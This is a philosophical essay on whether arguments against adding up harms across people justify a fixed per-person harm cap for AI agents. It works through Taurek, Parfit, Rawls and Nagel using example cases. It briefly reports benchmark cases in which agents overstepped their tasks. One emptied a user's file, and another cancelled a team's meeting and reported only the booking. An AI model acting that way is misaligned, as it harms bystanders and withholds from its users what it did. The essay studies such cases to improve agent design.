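# Do arguments against adding up harms support a limit on what an AI agent may do to any one person?

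## Four rules an agent could follow when its actions harm people

Aggregation, in moral philosophy, means adding up different people's gains or losses and using the total to decide what to do. Utilitarians and cost-benefit analysts routinely work this way. An AI agent, meaning a program that carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands, moving files or booking rooms, could do the same when its actions harm bystanders. It would add up the harm to everyone affected and choose the course with the smallest total. But when enough people would each lose something trivial, the course with the smallest total may put all the harm on one person and hurt him badly.

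Between 1971 and 1998 the American philosophers John Rawls, Robert Nozick, John Taurek and T. M. Scanlon each argued, on different grounds, against deciding what to do by adding up harms across people. A designer who gives up adding can choose among several other rules for an agent. One is a fixed limit on the harm it may do to any one person, a simple remedy that the philosophers' arguments seem to suggest. Telling the rules apart takes some definitions and a few worked cases.

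### Side effects and the penalty for them

A side effect is a change an agent causes that is not part of its task. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that has to cross a room quickly when a vase stands on the shortest path. Breaking the vase saves time, and the task includes no penalty for it. But a designer cannot forbid all irreversible changes, because some tasks require them. Making an omelette, for example, requires breaking eggs.

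Tests of software agents now provide further examples. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to append a second file to a first and renumber the lines, using a script that would not append the same material twice. One agent did this by emptying the second file, which the user had not asked it to change. Leading agents completed 95% of the benchmark's 150 tasks on average, but only 37% without the harm the researchers were looking for. The tasks were chosen because weaker agents had already caused harm on them, so these figures do not estimate how often harm occurs in ordinary use. The harm in *VeriHarm-Bench* often falls on the user, but in some of the cases in *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) it falls on other people. In one case, an agent told to book a room for eight found a team's recurring meeting in the only suitable room, cancelled the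 meeting, and reported only that the booking was done.

The usual remedy comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The designer subtracts a penalty for disturbing the world. In the version that Krakovna and colleagues use, the agent receives at every step

task reward − β × (deviation of the present state from a baseline state),

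where β is a number the designer picks. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the small gain from walking through the vase but does not outweigh the large reward for the omelette.

If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized for changes that other people make, so it has a reason to stop them. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent with this penalty takes a dish off a sushi restaurant's conveyor belt before a hungry customer can eat it. The inaction baseline, which is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, avoids this problem because the agent is penalized only for the difference between that and what did happen. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), researchers on side effects often choose a baseline of this kind. A refinement, the stepwise inaction baseline, is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing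 in place of its latest action only. The two versions differ over a sequence of actions, but they agree on a single decision, and each case below contains only one.

The designer also has to choose how to measure the deviation. Krakovna and colleagues noticed that a measure based only on whether the agent could still return to the baseline state penalizes one broken vase as much as a hundred. Their own measure averages how much harder it has become to reach each of many possible states. They also describe a more general kind of penalty that adds up losses over a list of "sources of value", each with its own weight. They did not put people on that list. If a designer does so and gives everyone the same weight, the result is a summed penalty, which is a deduction from the agent's reward in proportion to the total harm it does to everyone affected. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen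 and colleagues, 2021) came close to this by basing rewards on the expected welfare of others, with one formula that sums welfare and another that uses the welfare of whoever would be worst off. The motive for summing is respectable, since an agent that hurts a hundred people should be penalized more than an agent that hurts one of them.

### Harm to one person

A summed penalty needs a figure for each person. Let b_i stand for how well off person i would have been had the agent done nothing, and u_i for how well off she is after it acts. The harm to her is then

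h_i = max(0, b_i − u_i).

Someone who would have been at 80 and ends up at 20 suffers a harm, h_i, of 60. Someone who would have been at 80 and ends up at 90 has an h_i of 0 rather than −10, so her gain cannot cancel another person's loss. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) also defines counterfactual harm so that it is never negative. The summed penalty is β times the sum of all the h_i.

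Inaction is a convenient but contestable point of comparison. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, also treat harm, roughly, as a shortfall from a default level of welfare, but they deny that the default should always be the result of doing nothing. They consider a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, while another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive. Compared with no treatment, the milder option harms nobody, and the harsher one harms the 10% of patients whom it kills but who would have recovered untreated. By the same measure, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, although half her patients die. Beckers and colleagues find this unacceptable and take a cured patient as the default instead. Using that default and a broader account of causation, they put the harm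 at 16% of patients for the milder treatment and 20% for the harsher one.

Their objection is strongest when people were already in danger before anyone acted. It is much weaker when bystanders were fine until the agent arrived, as the team with the meeting room was. In those cases, the inaction baseline is a fair measure.

### The rules

Suppose an agent has several options that would complete its task equally well, and it can foresee h_i for every person under each option. What should it do?

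Under the sum rule, the agent chooses the option with the smallest total of h_i. An agent with a summed penalty does this whenever its options have the same task reward. *On Limited Aggregation* (Tomlin, 2017) calls the corresponding view about whom to rescue Pure Aggregation. On that view, enough mild headaches would outweigh one person's death.

Under a per-person cap, the agent first discards every option under which anyone would suffer more than a fixed level of harm, c, and then picks the remaining option with the least total harm. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule with the same structure, called "harm-bounded alignment", which seeks the greatest total welfare subject to a floor under each person's welfare. The paper measures welfare against a system that chooses at random, not against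 inaction. A cap does not do away with aggregation, because the agent still compares total harm among the options the cap allows.

Under the largest-complaint rule, the agent identifies the largest loss any one person would suffer under each option, then chooses the option where that loss is smallest. A complaint is one person's objection, on her own behalf, to what the agent does. The number of people with complaints does not affect the choice. The rule corresponds to what Tomlin calls Anti-Aggregation, the view that a rescuer should satisfy the strongest claim however many people have weaker ones.

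The largest-complaint rule compares people's losses, whereas maximin compares the levels at which people end up and tells the agent to make the worst-off person as well off as possible. Suppose an agent must either lower a prosperous person from 95 to 35 or lower a poor person from 30 to 20. The largest complaint is 60 in the first case and 10 in the second, so the largest-complaint rule protects the prosperous person. Maximin protects the poor one, because the worst-off person ends up at 30 if the prosperous person bears the loss and at 20 if the poor person does. The two rules are easy to confuse. *Bounded Morality* (2026) introduces contractualism, the family of theories to which Scanlon's belongs, through the strongest reasonable objection, but then gives it a formula that takes the minimum of people's welfare.

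The relevance rule falls between summing all harms and never summing them. A claim is what a person can ask of the agent because of what she stands to lose or gain. On a relevance view, lesser claims may be added up against a greater one only if each is close enough to it in strength. In Tomlin's example, enough people facing paralysis might together outweigh one person facing death, but no number of people with mild headaches could. To apply this to harms, the agent compares two options, ignores any harm under either that is smaller than a set fraction of the largest harm under the other, and chooses the option with the smaller remaining total. The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve's fuller version also gives extra strength to the claims of people who are worse off to begin with. Tomlin shows that the phrase "strongest competing claim" has two readings, which can give different results when people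 on the same side stand to lose different amounts. In the cases below, people on the same side always stand to lose the same amount.

Tomlin and the philosophers he discusses write about a rescuer who cannot help everyone. The rules above apply their comparisons to an agent that does the harm itself, and this extension will need a separate defence.

### Four forced choices

Under an inaction baseline, an agent that does nothing harms nobody by definition, so it could satisfy any of the four rules by stopping. The rules will conflict only when stopping is not an option. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an agent driving a car on a highway, where doing nothing probably means a crash. The inaction baseline itself fails in that setting. As Krakovna and colleagues observe, the agent would not be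 penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway, and a designer would need a better default, such as following the road.

A more ordinary reason is that the task has to get done. Suppose an agent must install an urgent security update on a server with many users, but the disk is full. It can either delete one person's files to make room or briefly slow the service for everyone. It has no other option, and the operator will not accept an unprotected server. In other versions, the choice is between one person's files and the less important files of a few others. The table shows four such choices, with the cap c set at 50 and the fraction in the relevance rule set at one half.

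| Case | The choice | Totals | Sum rule | Per-person cap | Largest-complaint rule | Relevance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 to one person, or 0.01 to each of 10,000 | 60 or 100 | Harms the one | Spares the one | Spares the one | Spares the one |
| Q | 60 to one person, or 40 to each of three | 60 or 120 | Harms the one | Spares the one | Spares the one | Harms the one |
| R | 45 to one person, or 0.01 to each of 10,000 | 45 or 100 | Harms the one | Harms the one | Spares the one | Spares the one |
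| S | 60 to one person, or 70 to another | 60 or 70 | Chooses 60 | Forbids both | Chooses 60 | Chooses 60 |

Case P is the one that makes people uneasy about summed penalties. The agent deletes one person's work, a harm of 60, to avoid ten thousand momentary delays that total 100. Raising β makes the agent more cautious about side effects in general, but it doesn't change this choice because it multiplies both totals by the same number. The other three rules all spare that person: the loss of 60 is above the cap, it is the largest complaint, and a delay of 0.01 is far below the 30 needed to count against it.

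In Q, the alternative is a serious harm of 40 to each of three people. Because 40 is more than half of 60, the relevance rule counts the three harms together and reaches the same verdict as the sum. If the threshold were above two thirds instead of half, the rule would ignore the harms of 40 and spare the one person. The cap and the largest-complaint rule spare him, and would still do so if there were a million people instead of three. Someone who likes the cap because of P has to accept this result too.

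Case R lowers the harm to the one person from 60 to 45 and keeps the 10,000 trivial losses. The cap no longer protects him, because both options are within the limit. The agent therefore decides by total harm, and he loses 45 so that each of the others can avoid losing a hundredth. The largest-complaint rule and the relevance rule treat him just as they did in case P.

The cap has a different weakness in Case S, where it forbids every option because they all exceed the limit. Wojtowicz and colleagues likewise say that their own proposal is sure to have a solution only if some available outcome meets every person's floor at once. If there is time, the agent could stop and refer the matter to a human, which is what Xie and colleagues think an ideal agent should do when it cannot complete its task without disrupting someone else's. If there is no time, the designer has to supply a second rule.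 Beckers and colleagues sketch one possibility in a related proposal, which adds a large fixed penalty to any policy that disproportionately harms a protected group, even a very small one. If every policy does so, they all receive the same penalty, and the choice depends on the sum of harms.

Minimising the sum of harms would give 60 in S, as would minimising the largest harm. The two fallbacks can disagree elsewhere. If an agent must either harm one person by 70 or harm three people by 60 each, it would choose the first option to minimise the sum and the second under the largest-complaint rule. So a cap is not a complete rule until its designer has chosen one of the other rules as a fallback.

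Setting the cap in each case at the lowest level that some option can meet, to avoid this difficulty, would turn it into the largest-complaint rule, with totals used only to break ties. Wojtowicz and colleagues include the equivalent of this moving cap among their floors, and they note that it limits the choice to outcomes that are best for whoever does worst. A cap differs from the largest-complaint rule because c stays the same whatever the alternatives are.

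All these verdicts assume that harms can be compared between people. Beckers and colleagues remark that adding harms up means treating one person's harm of 1 as identical to another person's harm of 1, and that it is far from obvious what would establish that. Some of the rules require more precise comparisons than others. To apply the largest-complaint rule, an agent needs to know only which of two losses is greater, and to apply the first step of the cap, only whether a loss is above or below c. To apply the sum rule, it needs to know the sizes of the losses. Squaring every harm in P would keep the individual losses in the same order, but the totals would become 3,600 for the one person and 1 for the ten thousand, so an agent following the sum rule would spare him. The figures in the table are therefore meant as final measures of how bad each loss is for the person who bears it, with its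 full severity already included.

The choice of 50 doesn't matter much either. For any cap above zero, we can construct a version of Q, with one person just over the limit and several others not far below it, and a version of R, with one person just under the limit and very many tiny losses on the other side.

An argument therefore supports a cap only if it supports the cap's verdicts in the cases where the four rules differ. An objection to totals that counts against the sum rule in P does not by itself give a reason to choose any one of the other three rules over the others. To support a cap in particular, the objection would have to give a reason why three harms of 40 may not together outweigh a harm of 60, while ten thousand harms of 0.01 may together outweigh a harm of 45. It would also have to give a reason why, in S, an agent that must harm one of two people does wrong even if it chooses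 the lesser harm.

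## Taurek: why more people harmed need not be worse

The sum rule treats harm to more people as worse than equal harm to fewer. Taurek (1977) denied this in *Should the Numbers Count?*, even when the harm is death. His main case, borrowed from Philippa Foot, is about someone who owns a life-saving drug that six people will die without. One of them needs all of it, while each of the other five needs only a fifth. Most people think the owner ought to save the five, special circumstances apart. Taurek thought the owner had no such duty, even if the choice were between one person and fifty. He set aside the option of helping nobody, so the owner, like the agent in cases P to S, has to choose whom to help.

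### What David may do

Taurek calls the one person David and first supposes that the owner knows and likes him. Many people who would tell the owner to save five strangers rather than a sixth would still let him save David. Taurek thinks these two opinions conflict. If the owner had promised the drug to the five, nobody would think that liking David released him from the promise. So if the size of the group gave him a real duty to save the five, liking David could not release him from that duty either. Taurek concludes that since the owner may save David, he never had a duty to save the five.

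Some readers will answer that saving David would be wrong. Taurek has a second argument for them, in which David owns the drug. Suppose someone tells David to give it away because five deaths are worse than one. David can reply, "Worse for whom?" He grants that his keeping the drug would be worse for each of the five, but giving it up would be worse for him. None of the five could expect David to die for him, and Taurek cannot see what they gain by asking together. David may therefore keep his drug, and Taurek adds that the five would be murderers if they took it by force.

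Taurek then extends the argument from David to everyone else. He sets aside special obligations, such as those of a parent, a doctor or someone who has made a promise. Without such an obligation, he holds, a third party can have a duty to spare C a loss at B's expense only if B would have had that duty himself, had the choice been his. David has no duty to die for the five, so a third party who owns the drug has no duty to let David die for them.

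### An arm or a life

Taurek applied this principle even when people stand to lose different amounts. Suppose B can save either his own arm or the life of C, a stranger. Many people would say that B need not give up the arm. If so, on Taurek's principle, a third party who can save either B's arm or C's life need not save the life.

Most people will find that hard to believe, but Taurek accepted it. He suspected that those who objected half believed they ought to give up their own arms but doubted that they could bring themselves to do it. They are more hesitant to demand the sacrifice from B when they picture themselves in his place than when they picture themselves as the third party, who keeps both arms whatever happens.

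Taurek did allow for a limit. He wrote that the difference between the two losses may become so great that he would spare C, but in just those situations he was inclined to think that B, too, should prefer that C be spared. For some people, the difference between losing an arm and losing a life is already great enough. He did not say how great the difference has to be, and he admitted that he did not know how to reconcile people who disagree about this.

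### Parfit's reply

The British philosopher Derek Parfit answered in the same journal a year later. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, pointed out that these three claims cannot all be true:

- If we could save one stranger's life or another stranger's arm, at no cost to ourselves, we ought to save the life.
- We need not save a stranger's life at the cost of our own arm.
- Whether we ought to save the stranger's life cannot depend on whether it would cost us nothing or our own arm.

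Taurek kept the second and third claims and gave up the first, while Parfit gave up the third. When people say that B may keep his arm, they mean that B may give some priority to his own welfare. Parfit calls such a permission agent-relative. It has limits, since B may not let someone die to save his umbrella. It also does not allow anyone to give the same priority to a stranger's welfare. A third party who saves B's arm is not saving his own, so B's permission does not apply to him. For the same reason, David's permission to keep his drug does not apply to a third party.

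Parfit answered the argument from friendship in a similar way. Losing someone we love would be terrible for us, and that could excuse us from saving five strangers. But if David is only an acquaintance we happen to prefer, few people would think the preference a good enough excuse.

The university course notes *Taurek's Three Arguments* suggest how Taurek could resist. If David may swallow the drug when it is within reach, he may surely swallow it when he needs someone to hand it to him. He and his helper then act together. If what they do together is not wrong, the helper does nothing wrong, and it should make no difference if the helper acts alone.

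But this assumes that David's permission extends to his helper, which Parfit denied. David has an excuse for not saving the five, because he would die if he did. The helper could give them the drug without sacrificing anything. Even if the rescue required a sacrifice, the helper would not be free to choose whom to save, as Parfit (1979) explained in *Correspondence*, a reply to Charles Fried, who had defended Taurek. Suppose someone could save either Fried's life or Fried's umbrella, and either would take a heroic sacrifice. He would be open to criticism if he saved the umbrella, even though nobody could criticise him for saving neither.

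The course notes also offer a deeper defence, which is that charity consists in taking up the perspective of the person we help. If so, a helper who takes David's side sees the choice as David sees it, and no further viewpoint exists from which five deaths are worse. That may be so, but it is a separate claim, and it has to be true before the step from David to the helper will work. Parfit's reply therefore defeats the argument from David's permission as an independent argument. (Taurek's own answer to Parfit came out in 2021, in the collection *Principles and Persons*.)

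An AI agent has a weaker claim to this kind of permission than Taurek's rescuer does. When it clears space on a full disk, none of the files are its own, and it loses nothing whichever it deletes. If a designer can learn anything from Taurek's argument, it must come from his claims about what makes an outcome worse.

### Losses that nobody suffers

Taurek accepted that five deaths are worse than David's for each of the five, but he would not call them simply worse. He thought that anyone who preferred a simply worse outcome would have a moral failing. David has no moral failing if he prefers the outcome in which he lives and the five die, so that outcome is not simply worse.

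Parfit rejected the first premise. He replied that people can prefer the worse of two outcomes without any moral failing when the better one would demand too great a sacrifice from them. Taurek gives no argument against this view, and it is at least as plausible as his conclusion.

Taurek's other reason is more persuasive. If a fire threatened six objects of equal value, he would save five rather than one, because five are worth five times as much to him. He did not think of people this way. The loss of a man's arm mattered to Taurek because it mattered to the man. When five people die, each loses his own life, and nobody suffers a loss five times as great as David's.

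Taurek then applied the point to smaller harms. He imagined a crowd asking a stranger to accept considerable pain so that each of them could avoid a lesser pain. He argued that if no member of the crowd can give the stranger a good reason to accept, the crowd as a whole can't either, because many people's minor headaches do not add up to anyone having a migraine.

Parfit replied that nobody thinks different people's headaches add up to one person's migraine. People who add up suffering think that many headaches might together be as bad as a migraine. A person might reasonably judge that fifty minor headaches would be worse for her than one migraine, and if fifty people have one headache each, there is about as much suffering as if she had all fifty. Parfit found Taurek's thought in C. S. Lewis, who observed that when two people in a room each have a toothache of intensity x, nobody is in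 pain of intensity 2x, but Parfit held that two toothaches are still more pain than one.

Parfit was right that such sums make sense, but it does not follow that they should decide what to do. Taurek can still hold the moral view that suffering spread over more people is no more important to prevent. Parfit thought almost nobody would accept this when the harms are equal. He described a less extreme position for very unequal harms. Someone could agree that many small harms are together the worse outcome and still hold that we ought to prevent one much greater harm, because preventing the worst outcome may not meet the most urgent claim. She could also agree that a rescuer should save a million people rather than one from the same harm.

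Case P has the same form as Taurek's headaches. The sum rule requires the agent to take 60 from one person because the others would otherwise lose 100 between them, but the most that any one of them can lose is 0.01. This is a good reason to doubt that the sum rule is right about P, and a person can accept it without agreeing with Taurek about David and the five.

### The coin toss

If all six people were strangers to him, Taurek would toss a coin, so that each had an even chance of survival. He thought this best expressed equal concern for each person. Parfit saw some value in giving everyone a chance but thought the extra lives outweighed it. He also denied that saving the larger number shows unequal concern: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." But a coin toss also treats people equally, since the procedure would be the same if any two of the six changed places, so the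 ideal of equal treatment does not settle which of them is right.

Doggett (2014), in *What Would Taurek Do?*, argues that Taurek did not think a rescuer must toss a coin, though many philosophers have read him that way. Taurek wrote that he would toss a coin, but elsewhere in the article he distinguishes what he would do from what anyone must do. His arguments also start from people who save themselves or their friends without tossing a coin. Doggett cites a report by the philosopher Frances Kamm that Taurek became interested in the problem through a conflict among his own children. In Doggett's view, a parent who settles such a conflict by eeny-meeny-miney-moe does nothing wrong, even though the rhyme does not give each child an equal chance, but it would be wrong to choose the richest or the cleverest.

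Lang and Lawlor (2016), in *Numbers Scepticism, Equal Chances and Pluralism*, agree that Taurek argued for something weaker than a requirement of equal chances, although they think equal chances mattered a great deal to him. In their view, his reasons for valuing equal chances should also have led him to give numbers some weight. Sušnik (2026), in *Counting Years of Life*, revises Taurek's argument, trying to keep its spirit by considering how many years a person can expect to live.

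If Doggett is right, an agent following Taurek could choose in any way that was not invidious, but if the common reading is right, it would have to randomise. Neither reading limits how much harm may come to whoever loses out.

Taurek lets numbers count in one kind of case. A volcano threatens an island with many people at the north end and a few at the south, and a Coast Guard captain can reach only one group in time. Taurek accepts that the captain may have a duty to go north, because the ship is not the captain's and the islanders all have an equal claim on it. If none of them knew beforehand where they would be during an eruption, they could all agree to a policy of saving the larger group, because it would give each of them the best chance of rescue. But if some already knew they lived in the south, the policy would not serve them equally, and they could fairly object.

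An agent that looks after a shared server is more like the captain than like the owner of the drug. Suppose the 10,001 people in case P did not know which of them would have files in the way. Each would lose about 0.006 on average (60 ÷ 10,001) if the agent deleted the files, and about 0.01 if it slowed the service. If they cared only about average loss, they would agree to the deletion, which is also the better option under the sum rule. A user who already knew that her folder was the largest would be in the position of the southerners.

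*Save the Five*, a recent paper on Taurek, extends the point about ignorance without relying on any agreement. Suppose a die roll has determined which of six people is alone on the smaller island, and the rescuer does not know the result. Sending the ship to the bigger island gives each person a five-in-six chance of rescue, compared with one in six if it goes to the smaller island. The paper argues that learning a name or seeing a photograph could hardly cancel the duty to send the ship to the bigger island. Taurek's view would then apply, at most, where the rescuer knows the people well but cares specially for none of them. Software that handles thousands of accounts is rarely in that position.

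### Unequal harms

In most of the choices an agent faces, the people affected stand to lose different amounts, unlike David and the five. Under Taurek's principle, the agent may take either side in these choices, however many people are on each, unless someone on one side would have a duty to accept their loss to spare someone on the other side a greater one.

In P, one person stands to lose 6,000 times as much as any of the others, a gap wide enough for Taurek's exception if any is. If so, each of the 10,000 should accept a moment's delay, and the agent should spare the one. In Q, a person could save a stranger from a loss of 60 by accepting a loss of 40. If B may keep his arm while C dies, nobody has to accept that loss. The table compares these results with those of a cap set at 50.

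| Case | The choice | Per-person cap | Taurek's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 to one person, or 0.01 to each of 10,000 | Spares the one | Spares the one |
| Q | 60 to one person, or 40 to each of three | Spares the one | Permits either |
| R | 45 to one person, or 0.01 to each of 10,000 | Harms the one | Spares the one |
| S | 60 to one person, or 70 to another | Forbids both | Permits either |

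The two agree only in P, and they may not agree even there. Taurek said only that he was "inclined to think" that B should give way when the gap is wide. He later considered a stranger who will suffer great agony unless someone else accepts a relatively minor pain. He wrote that it would perhaps "not be unseemly" for the stranger to ask that person to think about it carefully. Parfit took this to imply that nobody has a duty to accept a minor pain to spare a stranger agony. If that was Taurek's view, it allows the agent to harm the one person in P too.

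Taurek's test also differs from the largest-complaint rule, which would require the agent to choose 60 over 70 in S. He explicitly denied arguing that a rescuer ought to spare one person just because her pain is greater than anyone else's. He therefore avoids an objection by Michael Otsuka, which Cohen revises and defends in *Don't Count on Taurek*. In the example, a doctor has three pills and four patients who cannot move their arms or legs. One pill would restore both arms to A, B or C, and more pills would not help them further. Susan would regain one arm with the first pill, the other arm with the second and a leg with the third.

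Suppose the doctor must always prevent the greater of any two people's losses. Each pill would restore two arms to A, B or C but only one limb to Susan, so a doctor deciding one pill at a time should give one each to A, B and C. But if numbers do not count, Susan should have all three pills, because regaining three limbs is better than any one of the others regaining two, and so the doctor's preferences are circular.

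Cohen thinks a revised version of this argument refutes Taurek without using any premise that Taurek explicitly rejects. But the revised version still uses the premise that the doctor must prevent the significantly greater of two serious harms. Taurek rejected that premise when he allowed a third party to save one person's arm rather than another person's life.

Taurek's exception for wide gaps brings the problem back, however. Suppose a loss ten times as great is enough to create a duty. There are 100 pills, and each could relieve Susan's suffering by 1 unit or that of one of 100 other patients by 10. Each of those patients can benefit from only one pill. If we consider the pills one at a time, each should go to someone other than Susan. Yet all 100 pills together would relieve her suffering by 100 units, ten times what any other patient would lose, so she should have them all. An agent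 that compared people in pairs and ignored numbers could not settle on an option here, but an agent using the largest-complaint rule could, because that rule gives each option a single score.

None of this gives a designer a level at which to set a cap, because Taurek always compares one person's loss with what somebody else would lose, and a cap is a fixed number. If we divide every loss in P by ten, so that one person would lose 6 and each of the others 0.001, the ratio between the losses is unchanged and Taurek's exception still protects the one, although 6 is far below any likely cap. If one person would lose 95 and another 90, the exception protects neither, although both losses are far above such a cap.

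When every loss is below the limit, as in R, a capped agent also goes back to adding up losses, which Taurek found confused. People who share a server could still agree in advance to a cap, just as the islanders could agree on where to send their ship. Their agreement would then be the reason for the cap, and they could make it whether or not Taurek is right about adding up losses.

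## Rawls and Nozick on the separateness of persons

Someone can agree with Parfit that ten thousand short delays can add up to more harm than one lost folder, and still ask why that total should decide what happens to the folder's owner. Rawls thought utilitarians wrongly treat a choice that affects many people as if it were one person's choice about her own life. His objection rests on what philosophers call the separateness of persons, the idea that one person's gain does not make up for another person's loss.

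### The step from one life to many

Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999), starts with how a person makes decisions for herself. She may accept a loss now for a greater advantage later. Suppose she must lose either 60 at once or 0.01 on each of 10,000 days. If she cares only about her total loss, she will choose to lose 60, because the small losses add up to 100. Rawls's utilitarian then asks why a society should not reason about its members in the same way. An agent that follows the sum rule in case P makes the same choice as this woman, except that one person loses 60 so that ten thousand others avoid losing 0.01 each.

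Some utilitarians have come close to arguing like this. Steuwer's doctoral thesis, *One by one*, cites J. J. C. Smart, who noted that it is rational to bear the pain of the dentist to avoid a toothache and asked why we should not impose similar pains on some people to spare others. Rawls traced the appeal of the argument to an imaginary spectator who feels everyone's desires as if they were his own. This spectator could sensibly balance one person's loss against another's gain, because he would experience both. Real people do not share their experiences, and Rawls concluded that "Utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons."

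Rawls argued that although it is rational for a person to accept a smaller loss to avoid a greater one, it does not follow that a society may impose a smaller loss on one member so that others avoid a greater total. When someone goes to the dentist, the person who bears the discomfort also avoids the toothache. Rawls also expected the conclusion to be false, because the right principle for regulating something depends on what kind of thing it is, and a society consists of many people with separate aims.

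This does not show that the conclusion is false. Rawls called the argument the most natural route to utilitarianism, but not the only one. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian philosopher whose utilitarianism Rawls took as his model, thought the distinction between persons was fundamental to what it is rational for an individual to do. Steuwer points out that Sidgwick remained a utilitarian because he did not think the theory depended on extending one person's prudence to everyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, a utilitarian can also reverse the argument, starting from the claim that it is rational to minimise losses, whoever bears them, and treating a person's choices about her own life as the special case in which only one person is affected.

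Steuwer accordingly distinguishes a requirement on the arguments for a moral principle from a requirement on the principle itself. A designer who adds up harms may want the agent to do less harm without imagining that the bystanders are one person. Separateness counts against her rule only if it restricts what the agent may do, and it could do so in at least three ways. It could mean that a gain to one person never compensates another for a loss, that everyone must be able to accept the arrangement they live under, or that we may not use one person for the benefit of others.

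### Losses without compensation

Steuwer describes the philosopher John Findlay's argument about why compensation works within a life. Someone can look back on a holiday as a whole and decide that a bad start did not spoil it, but nobody can look back on ten thousand people's lives in that way. Nozick wrote that a person who bears a loss for others "does not get some overbalancing good from his sacrifice."

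The measure of harm in cases P to S already incorporates part of this idea, since one person's gain never reduces another's h_i. The agent still deletes the owner's files in P under the sum rule, because the rule compares his loss with the losses that other people would otherwise suffer. Sparing them those losses does not compensate him either. But if this lack of compensation is enough to forbid the deletion, it also forbids slowing the service, since each of the ten thousand would lose 0.01 and receive nothing in return.

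A rule against all uncompensated losses is a per-person cap with c set at zero, and it forbids every option in all four cases. Its critics call this kind of morality Paretian, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, because it never requires anyone to accept even a small loss for the benefit of others. David Brink, one of these critics, thinks such a rule makes sense as a principle of rationality, because someone who makes a sacrifice at one time can receive the benefit at another. But in his view, it would leave nobody with a duty to help anyone else if it were a principle of morality.

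A weaker version of the idea, that a greater gain can outweigh a loss without cancelling it, is easier to accept. Chappell (2012), in *The Separateness of Persons*, imagines Connie, who has enough anti-venom for only one of two poison victims. She realises that total welfare will be the same whichever she saves, and finds that she has no interest in whom to save. Something has gone wrong with Connie, but Chappell thinks utilitarians need not share her attitude, because they can accept this weaker version. Exchanging a banknote for two others of the same value leaves nothing to regret, but the death of one victim remains a loss even if saving the other was right.

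This version is compatible with all four rules, including the sum rule. It gives the operator a reason to apologise to the folder's owner and try to recover his files, but it does not require the agent to leave them alone. So the idea that gains do not compensate other people's losses supports either a cap of zero or no cap at all, but not a level in between, such as 50.

### What each person could accept

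Rawls based his own theory of justice on agreement. He imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own wealth, talents or aims, so that none of them could tailor the principles to suit themselves. He argued that the principles everyone would choose in this position are fair because the choice treats them all as equals.

The result depends on how these people choose. If each assumes she has an equal chance of being anyone and wants the best result on average, she will choose the arrangement with the highest average welfare. In cases P to S, where the same people exist under every option and only their losses differ, that is the option with the smallest total harm. So the users of a shared server could agree to the deletion in P if they did not know whose files were in the way. Rawls admitted early in the book that he had not yet ruled out an agreement on some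 form of utilitarianism, although he went on to argue that people in this position would reject it.

Thomas Nagel objected that this use of ignorance allows a person to balance different people's lives as if they were merely her own possible lives. A bad life that she might have had does not harm her if she never has to live it, but a real person has to live the bad life that the arrangement produces. Nagel considered another test, choosing the option that is least unacceptable to the person who finds it most unacceptable, but he doubted that this completely solved the problem.

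Nagel's test is the largest-complaint rule if people find an option unacceptable in proportion to what they would lose, and maximin if what matters is how badly off they would end up. Scanlon later built a theory on the related idea that an act must be justifiable to each person. None of these versions produces a fixed cap. A person who loses 49 so that others can avoid losing a hundredth each has almost as much reason to object as a person who loses 51, and nothing in Nagel's test makes that difference decisive.

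Rawls comes closest to a cap in his treatment of basic liberties. He wrote that each person has an inviolability that the welfare of everyone else cannot override, and that a just society does not trade these liberties for greater total welfare. This protection resembles a cap because it holds however much others would gain, but it covers particular liberties and does not set a level of harm. A person may lose a great deal of welfare with all her basic liberties intact, or be denied one of them with little loss of welfare.

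### Why maximin is not a cap

Rawls thought people choosing in his imagined position would also restrict economic and social inequalities to those that benefit everyone, especially the people with least. This is why he is associated with maximin, which puts the worst-off person first and can seem to guarantee that nobody will suffer too much for the sake of others.

But Rawls was writing about a society's basic institutions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that his contract is meant to set the general framework of a liberal society, not to determine moral principles. Parfit noted that Rawls would not apply maximin to individuals. A designer could reply that a policy for an agent used by millions of people is more like an institution than a single deletion is. Maximin still would not give her a cap, because it ignores how much people lose.

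Suppose X starts at 10 and Y starts at 100, and the agent has two options.

| Option | X ends at | Y ends at | Lowest level | X loses | Y loses | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 100 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 10 | 50 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Maximin picks B, because the worst-off person ends up at 10 instead of 9. Y then loses 50 so that X avoids a loss of 1. The largest-complaint rule picks A, where nobody loses more than 1. The sum rule, the relevance rule and a cap set at 1 or higher also pick A. Maximin would still pick B if Y fell to 10, a loss of 90.

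Maximin can even agree with the sum rule in P. Suppose the folder's owner has a welfare of 100 and would fall to 40 if the agent deleted it, while one of the ten thousand other users is already at 20, lower than anyone else, and would fall to 19.99 if the service slowed down. Maximin requires the agent to delete the folder. An agent rewarded only for the welfare of the worst-off person could take any amount from a prosperous bystander, as long as he did not become the worst off.

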